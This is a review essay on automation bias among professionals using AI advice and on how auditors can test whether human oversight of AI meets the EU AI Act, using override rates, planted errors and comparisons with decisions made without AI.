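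A lower threshold would help people who started out very cautious miss fewer real themes, but they would also accept more false ones. A forensic analyst who made the same change would accuse more innocent people, and she would find the change hard to notice because she would be right about as often as before.

Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their criterion (decision threshold) did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations shift experts' thresholds as much as novices'. That conclusion requires comparing the size of the shift in each group, because two groups can have similar average thresholds and still respond differently to advice. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles, so the result provides little evidence about professionals who make such judgements.

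### Doubting the advice and using it anyway

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared physicians' opinions of advice with its effect on their diagnoses. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

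Radiologists rated inaccurate advice 1.0 points lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Specialist knowledge therefore helped people judge the quality of the advice. It did much less to protect their diagnoses from inaccurate advice, since radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

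Radiologists also rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected the radiologists' real attitudes. An organisation with only the ratings might have expected radiologists to resist an AI's errors better than a colleague's.

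The physicians in both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. That doesn't happen in every profession or task. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where they received wrong advice, and call these physicians "susceptible". The published figures imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of the cases with inaccurate advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about 25% would get both wrong by chance. The same calculation gives 39% for the other physicians. These rates are close to the reported ones, so the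 experiment offers little evidence that some physicians are consistently easier to mislead than others.

### Changing a bad recommendation instead of rejecting it

Professional decisions often have more than two possible answers, and a clinician can use a recommendation without accepting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical-care physicians to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without the AI and 56.3% of the time when it recommended a single treatment, though this difference was not statistically significant. If they had followed every recommendation, they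 would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time.

They managed this largely through their choice of neighbouring treatments, those at most one step away in dose from the AI's recommendation. When the advice was poor, physicians chose these more often than they would have alone (38.8% compared with 25.5%), and when it was good, they chose them less often (21.3% compared with 48.7%). With poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. Physicians did not simply spot and reject the bad recommendations. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen the recommendation, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

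A physician who adjusted a recommended dose could truthfully say that she had not followed the AI, even though it had shaped her choice. Seven physicians commented that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had received single recommendations.

Simple agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an AI look more influential than it was. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Final decisions agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. To see how much of that agreement came from the advice, the researchers also calculated an influence index:

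influence index = reliability of agreement after advice − reliability of agreement before advice

Reliability here measures how consistently two raters agree, usually after allowing for chance. The radiologist in the earlier example agreed with the AI on 70 of 100 scans before seeing its answers and on 85 afterwards. If they would agree on half the scans by chance, the reliability rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the index is 0.3. The highest index in the four studies was 0.27, for X-rays.

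The clinicians who read magnetic resonance images often ignored advice that would have helped them. When the AI was right, their odds of keeping a wrong answer were about seven times their odds of correcting it. By the same formula, the ratio for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study is about eleven. People in either group could have accurately reported that they trusted their own judgement, but that report would not have shown how much accuracy they lost by doing so.

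### Recruiters with a better AI

An AI that is usually right may give professionals less reason to look for errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from a survey that tested people's skills. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AIs, and he told them in advance how accurate their AI was. One AI was almost always right, one was right about 85% of the time, and one about 75%.

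The table leaves out the near-perfect AI. Its last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Rejected its wrong recommendations | – | about 95% | about 52% |

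Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent much longer on each application than recruiters with the more accurate AI, but they did not click on significantly more of the information. Their decisions were not significantly more accurate either. They scored higher only on a scale that also counted how confident they were in each decision, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

The last row is possible because there were only two answers, so every correct decision meant either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice:

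share of wrong advice rejected = (share correct − share followed + AI's error rate) ÷ (2 × AI's error rate)

The result fits the idea that recruiters with the better AI paid less attention and missed more of its errors. But the two AIs made different errors, and those of the weaker AI may have been easier to spot.

Recruiters did poorly with the better AI partly because they paid less attention, but also because they rejected an estimated 22% of its correct recommendations. They lost more correct answers this way than they gained by catching its errors. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time, rather than 74%.

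Similarly, recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained more than the others from the weaker AI but less from the near-perfect one. The weaker AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points among experienced recruiters and 0.4 points among the others, while the near-perfect AI raised it by 10.9 and 16.8 points respectively. Experienced recruiters were apparently more willing to overrule an AI, regardless of its accuracy.

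### What professionals say about their own reliance

Professionals' trust ratings are about as weakly related to their behaviour as other people's are. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists' trust in the AI accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice, a correlation of about 0.24. The student-support experiment found a similar correlation of 0.25. The paper on dermatologists reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in the two reliance ratios, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures look like correlations printed as percentages. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their right answers.

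*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether professionals know what influenced them. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe two drugs for a series of patients, sometimes with an AI's suggested doses and sometimes also with an explanation. Doctors who later rated the explanations as more useful had not prescribed closer to the AI's doses, which led the researchers to doubt the value of self-reports.

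But the doctors as a group may have judged the explanations well. They rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and the explanations added almost nothing to the effect of the suggestion, which shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The researchers also compared doctors' opinions of the explanation with how closely they followed the recommendation, and a doctor can follow a recommended dose while finding the explanation for it useless.

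Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe (962 times per scenario, compared with 704), so they seem to have responded to something about the errors. Their ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. This doesn't show that they misjudged themselves, since people may keep looking at an explanation because they can't understand it.

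Professionals tend to describe themselves as independent when researchers ask them directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Some thought younger or less experienced colleagues were more at risk, much as people in the trolley experiment thought others were easier to sway. Three trainees admitted that an AI had once come close to influencing them strongly. The study did not compare these accounts with the trainees' decisions.

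None of these studies reports whether professionals accurately judge how much an AI changed their decisions, or whether those who report more influence were in fact influenced more. At least two existing datasets could help answer these questions. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to rate their agreement that they had ignored the AI's advice and that they had known when to follow it, but his paper doesn't compare their answers with what they did. Sivaraman and colleagues asked physicians about the AI's influence after every case, but their main analyses use the answers to support the written comments and don't test whether each physician's answers matched her choices.

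The older research on stockbrokers and doctors doesn't answer this question, because neither group was using an AI. Experience could even make self-reports less accurate if, as Ericsson and Simon argued, people remember little about carrying out well-practised steps. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans may be much better than a trainee at seeing that a label is wrong, but no better at saying whether the label determined her answer.

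## What can an audit of human oversight learn from asking the overseers?

Nobody has shown that radiologists, recruiters or other professionals can say accurately how much an AI influenced them. This matters to auditors because European law will soon require effective human oversight of many AI systems, and interviewing the overseers is one of the easiest ways to check it.

### What the law requires

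The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

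Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for AI in listed areas such as hiring and education, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems that reach the market earlier are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Vicente and Matute point out that the Act itself doesn't define adequate supervision.

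In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce because awareness is an inner state and providers may think a notice about automation bias is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to assess whether the measures work. They also argue that the organisations using the AI share the duty, since workload and training affect automation bias and the provider controls neither.

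The tissue experiments show why awareness is a weak test of oversight. An auditor who checked only whether the volunteers knew the AI could be wrong would have passed most of them, despite the wrong labels they accepted.

### Rules that assume people can do the job

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Green found that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled algorithms, they often did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had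 recommended releasing.

Green also objects that these rules make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for their errors to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the people operating it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

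But Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. People do catch some errors. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and the physicians in the sepsis experiment improved on many of an AI's poor recommendations. Some decisions also depend on individual circumstances that fixed rules can't anticipate. Green proposes that a public agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and that the public should then review and approve the plan.

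This proposal seems easier to defend than a general claim that human oversight works or fails. The value of oversight depends on how many errors the overseers catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change, and in the experiments these numbers differed greatly between tasks. An organisation therefore has to measure both for its own staff and AI.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

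Checklists are an easy place to start. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist questions, such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether the interface helps to reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case.

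A checklist can reveal that oversight is impossible, for example because overseers have no way to override the AI, but it can't show that they know when to override it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a human reviewer is present but can't in practice judge independently, and it recommends testing whether reviewers can.

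The table shows what auditors can learn from the overseers and their decisions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and surveys | What overseers believe, and the reasons they give for skipping checks | How many errors they miss |
| Override rate | How often they change or reject recommendations | Whether those changes were right |
| Decision times | That some decisions were too quick for a proper check | Whether the slower decisions included one |
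| Planted errors | What share of a given kind of error they catch | How well they would decide without the AI |
| Comparison with cases judged without the AI | Whether the AI makes decisions better or worse overall | Which individual decisions it changed |

Decision times are useful mainly when they are very short. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for lapses of attention in the time stamps of overseers' decisions. Someone who approves a 40-page application in six seconds can't have read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have read it closely or been interrupted. The people who checked emissions figures spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

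### Why override rates mislead

Software can easily record how often overseers override an AI, and a very low rate looks like rubber-stamping. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But a higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two overseers each override 100.

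| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody overrides the AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overseer who recognises most errors | 90 | 10 | 980 |
| Overseer who overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |

Both overseers have an override rate of 10%, but one prevents most of the AI's errors and the other nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. An overseer who couldn't recognise errors could therefore still meet a 10% override target.

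Override rates can mislead even when an auditor looks only at recommendations known to be wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements pointing towards guilt or innocence, two of them less clearly than the rest. Participants also saw the probability of guilt rated as high or low by what they believed was an AI. The researchers had chosen the ratings to match the witness statements in the first two cases and contradict them in the third.

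About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first. They confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low, then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
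| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 15 | 10 |
| Changed it to "medium" | 35 | 32 |
| Changed it to the right answer | 26 | 32 |
| Gave the right answer in their own judgement | 28 (36.8%) | 49 (66.2%) |

Of the 150 people, 25 (16.7%) accepted the wrong rating, 58 changed it to the right answer, and 67 chose "medium", which avoided the AI's answer without correcting it. The override rate in a log of these decisions would be 83%, which would look like excellent oversight even though fewer than half of the people corrected the error.

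People's own judgements show how much harm the override rate misses. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Assignment to the groups was random, so the wrong rating probably caused most of the difference, even though few people accepted it.

Among the people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a right answer. At most ten of them can have adopted the AI's answer, so at least seven must have moved to "medium". Someone who learns that an AI disagrees with the witnesses may reasonably become less certain, but an auditor would be wrong to count each of these changes as a caught error.

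The pattern reversed in the first two cases, where the AI was right. Of the people who saw its rating first, 63.2% judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. If each person's two answers were independent, these figures imply about 80% and 59% correct per case. Over all three cases, people who saw the AI's rating first would then have been right about 65% of the time, and people who judged first about 62%. An audit would have found the AI very helpful or very harmful depending on whether it included only right ratings or only wrong ones.

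The benefit of right ratings may not be reliable. Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, with no ambiguous witness statements. Wrong ratings again moved people's judgements by nine or ten points towards the AI's answer, but right ratings no longer made a significant difference.

RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, shows how little we can learn about real decisions from an override rate. Agudo and colleagues cite a press report that officials agreed with the system 96.8% of the time. They also cite an official evaluation in which only 18% of the prisoners the system had classed as high-risk reoffended.

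The two figures suggest that officials accept many bad ratings, but they don't prove it. The 96.8% covers prisoners at every level of risk, while the 18% covers only those with a high rating. If most prisoners had a low rating and few of them reoffended, officials could agree with nearly every rating and usually be right. The agreement rate also partly reflects the rules, because officials need a second person's approval to change a rating. To find out whether officials recognise bad ratings, an auditor would need to compare the ratings they changed with those they kept.

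### Testing overseers with planted errors

A planted error is a recommendation that somebody has made wrong on purpose, so the auditor knows the right answer and can see whether the overseer catches it. If the overseer misses a share m of such errors, the chance that she catches all of n planted errors is:

chance of catching them all = (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose she catches all 59 errors. If she normally missed 5% of errors, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it would be lower if she missed more. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%. This means that overseers who miss at least 5% of errors would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that her miss rate is below 5%.

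| To show a miss rate below | Planted errors needed if she misses none | Planted errors needed if she misses one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring a perfect score would fail many good overseers. Someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of catching all 59 planted errors. If the test has 93 planted errors and allows one miss, her chance of passing rises to 76%, and a pass supports the same claim about the 5% limit. The auditor has to choose the number of errors and allowed misses in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the overseer passes will eventually get a pass by luck.

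The calculation works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. People in the emissions task caught most of the mistyped figures but missed most of those that broke the reporting rules. An auditor who planted only typing errors would have thought those people were quite good at catching errors. The best source of planted errors is a random sample of mistakes the AI has made, though that leaves out mistakes nobody has discovered.

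It also assumes that each error has the same chance of being missed, whether or not the overseer missed the others. If she notices all 59 errors on a quiet morning, the test shows little about how well she would notice them at the end of a night shift. The auditor should spread the errors across her ordinary working conditions.

If the 59 planted errors go to randomly chosen members of a team, the result describes the team's average and could hide a very poor overseer. In a team of 20, each person would see about three planted errors. Someone who misses half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

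Finally, the auditor has to define what counts as catching an error. In the criminal cases, changing a wrong rating to "medium" still left the answer wrong. The auditor also has to record how many correct recommendations the overseer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 59 errors.

### Errors are easier to miss when they are rare

Airport security has long used a form of planted error. At many airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners report them. One reason is that real weapons are rare. In laboratory versions of the task, people miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one than when half do.

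Signal detection theory helps to explain why the same could happen with an AI that is nearly always right. An overseer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should demand stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a recommendation are equally bad, her best criterion is:

best criterion = ln(share right ÷ share wrong) ÷ sensitivity

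For an overseer with a sensitivity of 2, this gives the following results.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations she accepts | Right recommendations she rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

She is equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in all three rows. When only 1% are wrong, she accepts most of the wrong ones because nearly every recommendation that looks doubtful is right. Even if accepting a wrong recommendation were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, she should still accept about 56% of the wrong ones. Real people don't adjust their criterion this precisely, but the calculation shows that an overseer can miss most rare errors without being careless.

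Planting errors can inflate this overseer's score. If the AI is normally wrong 1% of the time and planted errors raise that to 10%, she would catch 46% of the errors during the test but only 10% afterwards. The auditor could avoid this by making planted errors just 1% of the overseer's workload, but 59 planted errors would then require 5,900 recommendations, or 118 working days at 50 a day.

An organisation could instead plant errors permanently, as airports do. The overseer would get used to seeing errors more often, so she might catch more of the real ones too. In the example, she would also reject 2% of correct recommendations instead of 0.05%, and the organisation would have to decide whether catching more errors is worth the extra rejections.

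### Cost, harm and consent

Langer and colleagues warn that tests of human oversight need people with expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and an organisation may have to repeat the tests when the AI or the staff change. They suggest using checklists where these give a clear answer and adding tests elsewhere. An organisation also has to weigh the cost of a test against the consequences of missed errors. If an AI makes 100,000 recommendations a year and 1% are wrong, overseers who miss 5% of the errors let through 50, while overseers who miss half let through 500.

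Unlike a planted picture of a gun shown to a screener, an error planted in a patient's diagnosis can hurt someone if it is missed. Old cases with known outcomes are the safest to use, though staff may remember them or notice that they are old. With current cases, somebody who knows the right answer has to step in before a missed error takes effect. This is practical for a loan application that takes a week to process, but much riskier in an emergency department.

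Overseers may also learn to recognise planted errors, for example because the cases have incomplete histories or repeat the same few mistakes. Their scores would then rise even if they handled real errors no better. To check for this, an auditor can have independent reviewers look for real errors in a sample of accepted recommendations. If overseers catch 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy to find or to recognise as planted.

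*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test AI judgement in science, and one of its steps would also help in an audit of human oversight. This step introduces one known error and compares a neutral version of the task with one that announces an audit. If overseers catch many more errors when they know about the audit, the announced version overestimates how well they normally catch them.

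Secret tests show more natural behaviour, but overseers may see them as a trap. An organisation can instead tell overseers beforehand that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong, without saying which, and explain what it will do with the results. Knowing this may make overseers more careful, so the results apply only as long as they expect further tests.

If managers punish people for missed errors, overseers can protect themselves by rejecting more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Speed targets create pressure to accept more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore says that overriding an AI should not hurt the careers of staff who have case quotas. It also recommends that training include AI advice known to be wrong, since missing an error there would do no harm.

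### What planted errors can't test

An auditor can plant an error only if she knows the right answer. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, an AI's provider considers the selection fair if the rate at which women are invited to interview is at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the AI selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, and a court might not use either standard. If an overseer approved the selection, the auditor couldn't simply mark the approval as an error.

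Planted errors also don't show whether people decide better with the AI than without it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and catching errors is only one way to do that. An overseer could catch 95% of planted errors but wrongly change so many correct recommendations that the organisation would do better without her. Or the AI could be so poor that she would decide better alone.

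To find out, the organisation could randomly choose some cases for staff to judge without seeing the AI's recommendation, and compare those decisions with the ones staff make after seeing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen that did this for pretrial decisions about defendants. People who saw an algorithm's risk score were no more accurate than people who didn't, and in some conditions the score widened racial disparities in their decisions. Override rates and interviews would not have revealed either result.

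### What overseers can tell an auditor

Suppose overseers miss 12 of 60 planted errors in a test. The result doesn't show why. If the auditor shows them the missed cases soon afterwards, they may explain that the source document opens in a separate program, that an override requires a long form, or that they thought a colleague had already checked. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and more training might not fix any of these problems.

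The overseers' explanations could be wrong, but the organisation can test them. If overseers blame the override form, the organisation can shorten it for a randomly chosen half of the staff and check whether that half catches more planted errors than the rest.

Auditors sometimes need to know what overseers believe. If half of them think they need a manager's permission to override the AI, that belief can stop them from doing so even if the written rules don't require it. Interviews can also reveal whether overseers have the time, information and authority to do the job, and whether they fear the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* treats most of these as conditions for independent judgement.

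Overseers can also describe errors that the auditor would not have thought to plant. For example, a nurse may have noticed that the AI confuses two drugs with similar names. The auditor can confirm this from the records and add the mistake to the next test. The number of such reports is harder to interpret, because an increase could mean the AI is getting worse or that staff have become more willing to report its errors.

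Here too, questions about particular cases are more useful than general ones. An auditor could ask an overseer which recommendation they last rejected and what made them doubt it, and then look up the case.
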